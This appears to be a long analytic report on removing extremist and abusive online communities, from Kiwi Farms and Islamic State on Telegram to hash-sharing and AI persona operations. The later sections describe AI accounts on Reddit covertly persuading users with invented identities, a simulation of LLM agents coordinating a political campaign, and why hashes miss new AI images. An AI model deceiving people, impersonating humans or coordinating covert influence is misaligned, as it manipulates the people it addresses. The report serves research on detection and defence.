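Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual users and half of the core members left. These figures overstate the effect of the disruption. The researchers counted 5,159 core members, who had written about 80% of the posts, and 52,430 casual users. Together with the 1,571 usernames that first appeared after 3 September, these make up all 59,160 users who had posted since January 2013. Someone who posted twice in 2015 and lost interest therefore counts as a casual user who left. The halving of daily activity is better evidence. Most of that drop came from people leaving, because core members who stayed still wrote about 3 posts a day, down from 3.5, and the remaining casual users posted as much as before.

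Of the 1,571 new usernames, 83 closely resembled old ones and probably belonged to returning members. The other 1,488 seem to have belonged to new people. In the first two weeks, their posts scored about 2 to 2.5 times higher for toxicity and identity attacks, well above the posts of members who had stayed. The scores then fell to the older members' level. The publicity may have attracted people who enjoyed the fight, but they were far fewer than the roughly 9,400 members who remained, and the data do not show a lasting change in how members wrote.

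Vu and colleagues measured activity on the forum, but the campaign aimed to protect people. They had no data on offline harassment, so they cannot tell whether the forum harmed half as many people once it had half the posts, or whether the committed members who stayed had always done most of the harm.

### Why Kiwi Farms came back

The forum's owner had complete copies of its content and the skill to run the site. After the security firms left, he built his own filter from free software, then moved the site to a hosting company he had founded. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) traces this work through the owner's public posts. By late October 2022, he had set up servers in different countries that relayed visitors' traffic to the main servers, much as Cloudflare's network does. Later he bought his own hardware so that no single host could shut the site down.

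The campaign was shorter-lived. Its tweets peaked at nearly 900 on 25 August and had almost stopped by late September. The activist announced that the forum was dead and that she was moving on. The companies also became less willing to act against the forum. Several backbone networks had refused to carry its traffic, but in January 2023 the owner said that none of the largest ones was still blocking it. He had asked members who were customers of these networks to complain, so the networks were under pressure from both the campaign and the forum.

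Vu and colleagues report that activity later returned to its earlier level, though further attacks pushed the forum mostly onto the dark web between May and July 2023. It was online in November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare took down much of the web. Yen still thinks that Kiwi Farms lost traffic and visibility, and that most sites lack the skill or determination to rebuild as it did. AI coding tools may be lowering that barrier, since an owner could now ask a model to design much of this set-up, but this is speculation, as the rebuilding Yen describes was one person's work.

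### Removal with and without warning

Squire compares four cases using two public rankings of websites. Alexa based its ranking largely on people who had installed its browser extension, while Cisco bases its Umbrella ranking on how often computers look up a site's address. Both rankings show a site's position relative to others, not its number of visitors.

In January 2015 the registrar for 8chan, an anonymous message board, cancelled the site's address over sexual images of children but let the owner redirect visitors to a new one. The site regained its old ranking in less than a month. In August 2019, after a gunman in El Paso had posted a manifesto there, Cloudflare and a different registrar dropped 8chan, this time with no redirect. It returned in November as 8kun and never regained its ranking. The fall probably looks steeper than it was, because news of the shooting had just pushed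 the site to one of its highest rankings.

The neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer lost its web address within days of the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in August 2017, and by Squire's count has had to move 16 times. By late November its Umbrella ranking was at a quarter or less of its former level. Alexa's data suggest that some early replacement addresses did nearly as well as the original, and that the site clearly declined only after about a dozen moves. If Alexa's data are right, the repeated removals hurt the site more than the surprise of the first one.

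Members of TheDonald, a forum for Trump supporters, had plenty of warning before Reddit banned it in June 2020. Reddit had restricted the forum the year before, and members had opened their own site by November 2019. By the time of the ban, Alexa regularly ranked that site among the top 10,000. After the Capitol riot, the site's owner closed it, and the community moved again and soon recovered.

Squire concludes that warnings help extremists regroup. TheDonald was also unusually popular, and it was an election year, so the warning doesn't fully explain how well it regrouped. But Kiwi Farms provides similar evidence. In July 2021 a registrar gave it 14 days to find a replacement, and it moved without interruption.

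A community can recover quickly and still lose much of its audience. TheDonald had more than 700,000 subscribers on Reddit and about 157,000 usernames on its own sites, although not all subscribers were necessarily active. The streamer Nick Fuentes kept his web address throughout but lost access to YouTube and then to the streaming service DLive. He had to pay for his own video service, where thousands of people watched each night, compared with tens of thousands on DLive.

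### How many companies have to act

Losing one host closed Parler for six weeks because it had no replacement ready. Kiwi Farms lost three security firms before it went offline, and it was back in little more than a week. The number of companies that must drop a site to close it depends on how quickly the owner can replace each one. If all of the largest backbone networks, of which there are only about 15, refused to carry a site, most people would be unable to reach it. At least four blocked Kiwi Farms at some point, but visitors could still reach it through the others.

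The effect of cutting off a site depends as much on its users as on its suppliers. Parler was easy to take down, but its users could open Gab or Telegram the same evening, so closing a site like it would do little unless the sites its users turn to also acted. Kiwi Farms was hard to take down, and its members found no equivalent, which may be why they came back so quickly. Closing a site like that would require suppliers to keep refusing it for years.

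Squire recommends a standing group of companies that would act together, expect sites to change names and suppliers, and give little notice of a permanent removal. Vu and colleagues doubt that governments could do the same through the courts. Under the UK's Online Safety Bill, which was before Parliament when they wrote, a regulator would need an order for each company in turn, and the delay between steps could grow from hours to months. They think removal works better when the police can arrest whoever runs the site. That may not be possible with Kiwi Farms, whose owner has publicly condemned the crimes that members committed.

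### Objections and replies

Neither Kiwi Farms nor Parler was itself illegal, and most posts on them were probably lawful. Parler sued Amazon the day after Amazon stopped hosting it. In its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that Parler had not claimed a violation of free speech rights, which bind only the government. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. The judge found that another clause let Amazon immediately suspend a customer in breach, and Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. It had admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. The judge refused to issue an emergency order but did not settle the case.

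*Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, presents two lawyers' views of the ruling. One thought that the contract worked unfairly and doubted that Amazon treats all its customers alike. Goldman is less troubled, arguing that Amazon risked prosecution if it knowingly served people who were planning crimes, and that Parler had chosen to depend on one host and not to moderate.

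Cloudflare had argued against intervening. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, published in late August 2022, Prince and Starzak compared withdrawing protection to a fire department ignoring fires at the homes of immoral people. They also wrote, without giving figures, that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made many more requests for it to drop human rights groups, often quoting the company's own reasons. Three days after that post, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince cited an "immediate threat to human life" that was growing faster than the police could respond, and complained that companies have no emergency procedure for involving the legal authorities. He also predicted that the forum would find other suppliers.

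The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says it would not miss Kiwi Farms but worries about which sites will be cut off next. In 2018 Cloudflare dropped Switter, a network where sex workers vetted clients, because of a US law against trafficking, and few people noticed. Small sites like Switter have fewer alternatives than Kiwi Farms did. In a joint statement, Protect the Stack, EFF and 56 other organisations ask companies that provide basic internet services to avoid policing content, with rare exceptions, and warn that the least powerful users would suffer most.

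EFF partly answers its own objection in a later article, which argues that a company that isn't crucial to keeping a site online, such as Cloudflare, should not claim the neutral status of infrastructure. Kiwi Farms supports this, since it survived without Cloudflare, but a site without a skilled engineer might not. The ADL thinks these companies act too seldom, and its *Keeping the Lights On* accuses Cloudflare of a record of serving violent extremist and terrorist sites. Squire found that in all four of her cases, companies considered removal only after violence or heavy publicity.

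Vu and colleagues regard a company's refusal to serve a site as a matter of contract and believe the harm can justify action. Governments face a stricter test under the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a measure to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. They argue that closing a whole community over one member's crime is unlikely to be proportionate, and that a measure is hard to call necessary if it does not work. Yen makes the more modest proposals that backbone networks disclose when and why they block a site, and that whoever loses a connection have a basic right to challenge the decision.

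## Joint action by several platforms: Islamic State on Telegram and the 764 network

The companies that dropped Kiwi Farms did so one after another, which gave its owner time to find replacements. Companies can also act together, either by removing accounts during the same few days or by sharing information. Police and online services tried removing accounts simultaneously against Islamic State on Telegram in November 2019. The evidence on that effort is field data about human users from before generative AI was widespread. Companies now share information about 764, a network that exploits children. The figures on that sharing cover 2023 to 2026, and most come from the companies' own industry bodies and have no control group.

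### The Telegram action of November 2019

Islamic State's supporters began moving to Telegram in late 2015. In April 2018 investigators took down the web servers behind Amaq, the group's news agency. This forced the propagandists to rely heavily on social media and messaging services, according to *EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda* (2019), a press release from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

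Between 21 and 24 November 2019, 12 EU countries and nine online services took part in a joint action. Europol, the EU's police agency, referred more than 26,000 items to the companies, which WNYC's *Islamic State 'Not Present On The Internet Anymore' Following European Operation* lists as videos, publications, accounts and channels. Europol cannot make companies remove content, so each company judged the items against its own terms of service. Spanish police also arrested a suspected core distributor. The BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine* reports that Telegram, by its own count, removed 2,096 accounts and bots on 22 November and 2,959 the next day, compared with 200 to 300 on a normal day.

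Some of the suspended accounts belonged to people who were monitoring the group. A French volunteer told GNET (2020), the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, that Telegram had mistaken the volunteers' accounts for part of the propaganda chain and kept no list of exempt users. A North American volunteer lost six months to a year of work and lost track of some important targets.

An official from Europol's referral unit told CTC, the West Point centre, that the unit normally starts from a single media file and does not investigate accounts. Before this action, however, it had worked with Telegram to map "the network of core disseminators". The action therefore targeted a cluster, and was closer to Facebook's removal of core members than it appears from the figure of 26,000 items.

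### How long the new channels lasted

Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter compared this action with a smaller one in October 2018. ICSR's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021), which summarises their study, describes a dataset of 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. (ICSR is a research centre on radicalisation in London.)

| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
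|---|---|---|
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average life of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day in a new channel | 4.6 | 56.8 |

The 2018 action had only a modest effect on Telegram, and supporters posted more links to other platforms afterwards. After the 2019 action, original posts, forwarded posts and links to other platforms all dropped sharply, and activity was still low when the researchers wrote.

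The table shows how hard supporters tried to recover. They opened almost nine times as many channels after the second action as after the first and posted in them 12 times as fast, perhaps because they expected to lose them. Multiplying the averages suggests that the new channels of 2019 published about 83,000 posts, compared with about 17,000 for those of 2018. Total activity still collapsed in 2019, so the loss of older channels must have far outweighed the replacements. Readers also had to find a new address every fortnight, and they would have to do the same if AI ran the channels.

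The researchers credit sustained pressure combined with police work. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the two, because the 2019 action was larger, lasted longer and included an arrest. There were only two actions and no control group. Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, had also died in a US raid in October 2019. Channels from 2019 had a year less to survive before the study ended, but 14 days is too short for that to explain much of the gap.

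### Where supporters went

After November 2019, supporters experimented with Twitter, Rocket.Chat, TamTam, nandbox and Hoop Messenger. Europol's official told CTC that this was not very surprising, because supporters had shown interest in some of these platforms in 2018. On each new platform, nobody could be sure who ran the channels that used the names of the group's outlets, Amaq or Nashir. Supporters warned one another against particular apps and channels. Thomas and Wahedi expected the same uncertainty to hamper Facebook's banned members.

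ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* calls the move to TamTam a failed migration. It also gives a rare count of how many subscribers a group can lose by moving. A neo-Nazi group that advises others on security had more than 13,000 subscribers on Telegram when it began moving to another app in September 2024. When ISD wrote, the group was approaching 1,000 on the new app, less than 8% of its Telegram total. The move was still at an early stage and Telegram had not yet forced the group out, so many subscribers had little reason to hurry.

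Many Islamic State supporters stayed on Telegram. *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram* (Gluck, February 2020) suggested that the group's next online home could be Telegram itself. GNET found supporters still there nearly half a year after the action, despite continuous pressure from the company. GNET's *Migration Moments* (November 2020) still described Telegram as the central coordinating forum for supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda and for several extreme-right groups. These findings contradict the Belgian federal prosecutor's office, whose spokesman told reporters in 2019 that Islamic State was, as far as he knew, "not present on the internet anymore". They are compatible with the fall in posts, since a group can stay on a platform with a much smaller presence.

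Online Jihad's *Understanding Salafi-Jihadi Communication* is more pessimistic. It argues that the network is far more resilient than when it relied on Twitter, and that no single removal can disrupt jihadists for long because they now use many platforms at once and each can direct people to the others. The Telegram study offers some evidence against this, since links to other platforms also fell after the 2019 action. But the study collected posts only from Telegram, so it cannot show how many readers had already saved an address on Rocket.Chat.

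### The 764 network

Members of 764 want access to victims more than a large audience, and the network has no equivalent of Amaq. A teenager in Texas started it in 2021 on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. It belongs to "the Com" (short for "the community"), a loose international collection of chat groups whose members engage in hacking, extortion or violence. Members of 764 and its offshoots gain status by coercing children into sexual exploitation and self-harm, and many are minors themselves. Some of these groups also use neo-Nazi or occult symbols, but specialists increasingly class them as nihilistic because they have no consistent political aim.

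Members typically meet children in an online game or on a social network, then move the conversation to a private chat on another service. The gaming company may see only a friendly greeting, and the chat service sees an account with no history, so neither can easily recognise the pattern alone.

Police have mostly pursued individuals. In April 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against two men accused of leading a 764 subgroup, one of whom was arrested in Greece. Al Bawaba's *Spain dismantles notorious 764 network, arrests 17-Year-Old suspected leader* (2026) reports an arrest in Spain last summer, though despite the headline, the suspect allegedly led only the network's Spanish operations. In September 2026, *764 Online Network Under FBI Investigation as Cases Surface in Los Angeles* (Song, 2026) reported multiple suspects in the Los Angeles area. Governments have also begun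 to treat 764 as an organisation. Canada added it to its list of terrorist entities in December 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly support the group.

No study has measured whether these arrests reduced the network's activity. The arrests could deter other members, particularly teenagers who thought nobody could identify them. However, someone with a few followers and a Discord account can start another offshoot, so removing a leader probably disrupts 764 less than it would disrupt a group with a media office.

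There is little evidence that 764 uses generative AI. The nearest figure comes from the child-safety programme Lantern, which introduced a label for "sadistic online exploitation" in August 2025, partly because violent extremist groups were committing such offences. By the end of the year, companies had shared 171 items under this label, 147 of them from gaming and related services. Of these, 99 were keywords or prompts that users had typed into AI systems, but Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* does not count prompts separately. The label also covers offenders with no connection to 764.

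### Why a hash can miss a new image

Most sharing between companies relies on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. The best-known hash database for terrorist material belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body founded by four companies.

1. One company finds a terrorist image or video and checks that it fits GIFCT's criteria.
2. Software converts the file into a string of numbers, the hash. The company adds the hash and a label to the database but keeps the file.
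3. Other companies compute hashes of files on their own services and compare them with the database.
4. When two hashes match, the receiving company decides what to do under its own rules. Nothing disappears automatically.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashes record an image's rough appearance, so they tolerate small changes. In a simplified example, software shrinks a picture to eight squares and writes 1 for each bright square and 0 for each dark one.

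| Image | Hash | Squares that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11001010 | – |
| Copy with a dark caption in one corner | 11001000 | 1 |
| New AI image of the same scene | 01100110 | 4 |

If the company treats up to one difference as a match, it finds the copy and misses the new image. Real hashes are longer. PDQ, which Meta published in 2019, produces 256 such digits. Companies usually treat two images as the same if their hashes differ in about 30 digits or fewer, while the hashes of unrelated images differ in about 128. If someone asks an image model for the same scene twice, the hashes of the two pictures may be no closer than those of unrelated images. Raising the limit would catch more versions but also flag more innocent pictures.

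Some makers of jihadist videos on TikTok use a filter to turn official propaganda into a cartoon. A perceptual hash may still match the result to the original if the filter keeps the layout and lighting of each frame, but probably won't if it redraws the scene.

Once a company has found and hashed an AI-made file, others can block its copies, which limits how far a popular fake spreads. Hashing cannot prevent the first upload, however, and AI increases the number of first uploads. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material online, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Some of that increase may reflect a wider search. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos of all kinds to its own hash list in 2025, according to its *Internet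 Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, so AI-made videos were about 1% of the additions at most.

People also make new versions without AI. In October 2026, GIFCT activated its emergency procedure over footage made by an attacker in Kuching, Malaysia. Within 31 hours, its members added about 826 visually distinct items to the database (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2026). A single attack can therefore require hundreds of hashes, though GIFCT does not say how many of the items were stills or excerpts from the same video.

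GIFCT (2025) reports that the database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024. They represented about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and only 200 documents. Text is a weak point because a language model can reword a manifesto endlessly. Telegram, where much jihadist material circulated, was not among the companies that GIFCT listed as using the database or preparing to use it.

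Seven companies, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, joined GIFCT in 2025, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), and the organisation activated its emergency procedures 14 times that year. It had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Members of its board said that extremists increasingly move between services.

### What signals about accounts add

Lantern, which the industry's Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies share file hashes and account signals. An account signal, such as a username, email address or profile link, points to a person rather than a file, so it remains useful however many new images that person makes.

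In one case, Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to be exploiting girls and coordinating with several other males. It reported the case to the US clearing house for such reports and shared Discord usernames and links through Lantern. Roblox used them to find other accounts belonging to someone it had already banned, and Discord banned further accounts. In another case, Meta's signals led the payments company Block to a network of 18 accounts connected to suspected sales of abuse material. Block had no image to match, and the Tech Coalition says the payments would have been difficult to recognise without Meta's signals.

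Most of what companies share through Lantern is of a different kind:

| Signals shared through Lantern, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |
| All | 983,602 | 100% |

By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled and had shared 2,047,982 signals since the launch. Receiving companies reported acting against at least 164,575 accounts in that time, about 31,500 of them in 2025. That year accounted for 48% of the signals but only 19% of the accounts. The Tech Coalition warns against comparing years, because companies keep changing how they count results and report them voluntarily. It also says companies are sharing fewer account signals than before, which could explain part of the gap, and it wants to reverse this decline.

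These totals count only action that the receiving company took in addition to the sender's, so they are a better measure than the number of signals. But they do not show whether offenders who lost accounts on several services stopped or soon opened new ones. Nobody has published a study that follows such people, as researchers did with Reddit's users on Voat.

AI appears in Lantern mostly as a tool that offenders can buy. Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-related material in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. The most common type was a link to an app that digitally undresses people in photographs. Sharing these links can help several platforms block an app's advertising at once, but it doesn't identify the app's users. All these signals came from social media companies, and the Tech Coalition wants AI companies to contribute in 2026.

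According to VOX-Pol, GIFCT set up a Signals Community of Practice in early 2026, where members develop a shared understanding of threats. Czerwinsky and Macdonald also suggest using the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI developers already share safety information, although it doesn't specialise in extremism. An AI developer might notice one customer generating posts for 50 accounts on four platforms, while each platform sees only a dozen ordinary-looking users. Sharing that customer's details would raise greater privacy concerns than sharing a hash, which contains no information about a user.

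### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services under Article 34 and reduce them under Article 35. Most of these companies published their latest assessments in late 2025 (Bernard, 2025, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*). Article 35 lists cooperation with other platforms, through codes of conduct and crisis protocols, among the measures a company may choose, so the Act encourages joint action without requiring it. Under Article 18, a service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must tell the authorities, but it does not have to warn other platforms.

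The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 likewise requires each service to assess its own risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend that certain services compare images with hashes of known child abuse material, which in effect makes them use shared lists. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed similar checks for terrorist content. The Act contains no general duty to pass account signals to competitors.

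Neither law overrides data protection rules, so a company needs a legal basis before it sends a user's email address to another company. Removing terrorist content now depends less on voluntary cooperation. In 2019, Europol could only ask Telegram to review such content, but since June 2022 a separate EU regulation has let national authorities order a service to remove it within an hour.

### Privacy and accountability

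BSR, a consultancy that the Tech Coalition hired to assess Lantern's effect on human rights, warned that if several companies acted on an unsubstantiated signal shared through Lantern, a user could wrongly lose access to many services at once. The Tech Coalition answers that each company must investigate independently. Lantern doesn't allow automatic enforcement, and when the suspected offender is a minor, companies send the signal only to the service directly involved. These rules matter for 764 because a child in the network may be both victim and perpetrator.

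Independent review takes staff, however, and BSR notes that offenders may gravitate to smaller platforms, which have fewer employees to do it. A small company that receives thousands of signals may be tempted to trust the sender instead of reviewing each one. Mistakes are more serious when banks and payment companies take part, because losing a bank account can affect someone's whole life. Three financial institutions had joined Lantern by the end of 2025, and BSR treats access to financial services as a gateway to other rights.

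GIFCT's database holds no personal data, but outsiders cannot easily check it because a hash is extremely difficult to turn back into a picture, and the company that submitted it may have deleted the original under its own privacy rules. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2024. Most of that feedback was agreement, which is reassuring if members gave it on a representative sample of entries. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* led to outside recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT said it would implement during 2025.

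Governments might also use shared systems to remove speech without going to court. Lantern's participants promise to accept no direct contributions from governments and to disclose any government request within 14 days. In referrals such as those of 2019, by contrast, the police choose the material and the company decides whether to remove it. Eurojust presents the company's review as a safeguard for free speech and the rule of law. But the review can also weaken both, because a company that wants good relations with the police has little reason to refuse, and a user who wants to challenge the removal has no court order to contest.

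## AI personas: a Reddit experiment, a simulated campaign and Moltbook

Removal weakens a human community because its members are hard to replace. Islamic State's readers had to find their channels again every fortnight, and some of Reddit's banned users never followed the others to Voat. An operator who fills a community with AI personas can replace a lost member in minutes. The evidence on such operations comes from a covert experiment on real Reddit users, a simulation with no human participants, posts on a social network for AI agents, and company reports on influence campaigns. None of it tested a ban, so any conclusion about removal has to be inferred from how each operation worked.

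### The five capabilities of a swarm

In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues defined a malicious AI swarm by five capabilities. The table compares these with what researchers and companies have seen so far.

| Capability | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agents keep steady identities and memories | Partly documented: the Russian accounts on X that US authorities exposed in 2024 had portraits and backstories |
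| They pursue a shared goal while varying tone and content | Partly documented: an operation in Israel ran automated accounts that wrote relevant comments under its main accounts |
| They adapt in real time to how people respond | Simulation only |
| They need little human oversight | Simulation only; by August 2026 Meta had not seen attackers use autonomous agents extensively |
| They work on several platforms | Documented, but for operations that people direct |

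Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections. They document that LLMs have changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings and that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also document a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. In their projections, swarms might map a platform's social networks to choose which communities to enter, or run millions of small experiments to find the most effective wording.

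The main harm they foresee is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm could supply hundreds of apparently independent voices. They describe this and the other harms to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank content and whether those platforms reward engagement regardless of who produces it.

In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used people to run fake Twitter accounts, and 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who cite this example, attribute part of this to the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI removes. But if the campaign had little effect because its posts mostly reached the same few people, writing more of them would not help. A swarm would also have to reach new people, and its ability to do that is a projection.

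They do not expect to stop every swarm, so they want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover. Platforms would continuously look for accounts that act together more than chance would explain, and outsiders would audit the results. This is a form of cluster-targeted action, and platforms would not have to decide what is true. However, genuine grassroots campaigns also produce bursts of activity, and attackers could train a swarm to imitate one.

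Stronger proof of identity would be the most direct way to make removed accounts harder to replace. Schroeder and colleagues suggest small subscription fees and cryptographic checks that a user is human. With a fee of a dollar a month, running a thousand personas would cost $12,000 a year, which is more likely to deter a teenager than a government. They accept that millions of people lack identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents need anonymity, so they propose letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously.

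They also propose labels on posts that probably come from a swarm, a network of research groups to pool evidence, and openly labelled AI accounts that reply with accurate information. They think these accounts may be the most dangerous of the proposals, because a government could use them to suppress dissent. Swarms could also sabotage the labels by filing false reports against real people. They doubt that platforms will act voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest excluding uncooperative platforms from advertising markets or app stores.

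### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

People post an opinion on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members, and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The subreddit forbids undisclosed AI content. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich broke that rule to measure how well LLMs persuade people who don't know they are in a study. The team set out its method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

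1. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions.
2. In one condition, the models saw only the post. In another, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
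3. For each post, the models wrote 16 drafts, and another model chose one by knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked that the comment was not harmful, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers posted 1,783 comments. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because people later deleted the others.

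| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's personal details | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI with only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personal details made little difference. The gap between AI and humans is large, but the comparison favours the AI because it submitted the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes even hurried replies. The AI with personal details still ranked in the 99th percentile against individuals who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. More than half of the posts are missing from the analysis. If people were more likely to delete a post when nobody had convinced them, the AI's rates are too high.

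Some of the AI's advantage may also have come from lying. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. An honest person without those experiences could not have written the same comments. The team did not report separate results for comments that used invented biographies.

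A delta also records what someone conceded in one conversation, which later experiments suggest is different from a lasting change of mind. AI persuaders beat skilled humans in the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), but a much longer field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found little change in participants' views. Those participants had agreed to take part and knew they might see persuasive material, so they may have been more guarded than Reddit's users.

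### Who noticed, and what removal could have done

The researchers originally tried to run 34 accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, so they could still read the subreddit but nobody else saw their posts. The other 13 continued for months. Together they posted about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that averaged 7,000 posts a day, and they earned over 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

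The team wrote that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Some readers may have suspected this privately, but the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief lawyer, said the company had not known about it until afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Something on the site therefore flagged most of the new accounts as suspicious, but nobody identified the remaining accounts as a group.

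Banning individual accounts only slightly hindered this operation. If 13 of every 34 new accounts survive, an operator must open two or three for each one that lasts. None of the accounts was a leader whose removal would have disrupted the operation, because the people in charge were in Zurich and did not post arguments themselves. Closing the subreddit would have punished the millions of people the researchers had deceived.

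Removing all 13 accounts at once would have ended the experiment, at least until the team built new ones. Reddit eventually suspended every account the moderators had listed, but it could do so only because the researchers had disclosed them, which a hostile operator would not do. A Reddit spokesperson said the company has since refined its automated tools to detect similar activity, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

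### The ethical dispute

The moderators told their members about the experiment in April 2025, after more than a month of exchanges with the researchers, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. They said they would have refused permission if the team had asked. They also objected to the false identities and complained, in a post that the database reproduces, that the team had changed the study without a formal ethics review of the change.

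The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that people who know they are being studied behave differently, and that a real manipulator would not ask for consent. Ho reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

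The university at first defended the project's value. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit then announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to consult online communities before experiments on them.

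The hardest question in the dispute is whether the deception was necessary. The 2026 experiments on expert persuaders obtained everyone's consent but didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview's discussions. Neither design shows how people react when they don't expect an experiment, so the Zurich team had a point about realism. But the team could have asked the moderators, who have helped other researchers, and expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

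The team reviewed each comment for harm, but much of the damage was to the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI's comments, argues that rules built around individual consent may miss this kind of harm. It suggests that researchers should consult communities, disclose AI authorship and never impersonate people in debate forums.

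Removing the accounts does not repair this damage. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some attackers may welcome exposure, because discovering a few AI personas makes people suspect everyone else. Announcing a removal may therefore spread some of the doubt the attackers wanted.

### A simulated campaign

Schroeder and colleagues recommend simulations because defenders cannot observe how a hostile swarm makes decisions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated version of X with 50 accounts, all run by the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents that had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from 2020, and half of the 40 were sympathetic to the campaign.

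At each of 50 steps, the agents saw a feed and decided whether to post, comment, re-share or follow. The researchers tested three versions of the campaign and ran each one three times. In the first, the campaign agents knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five steps and proposed strategies, and a separate program ranked the proposals and sent back the five best.

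| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible links between campaign agents in use | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in what pairs of campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary agents' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

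Telling agents who their teammates were connected the team almost as closely as joint planning did. On the other three measures of coordination, it produced about two fifths to three fifths of the total gain. Perhaps more surprisingly, the first column shows that agents that had never been told who their teammates were still picked a teammate 82% of the time when re-sharing, presumably because they recognised the same message and hashtag. Re-sharing at random would have picked a teammate about 18% of the time, since nine of the other 49 accounts were teammates.

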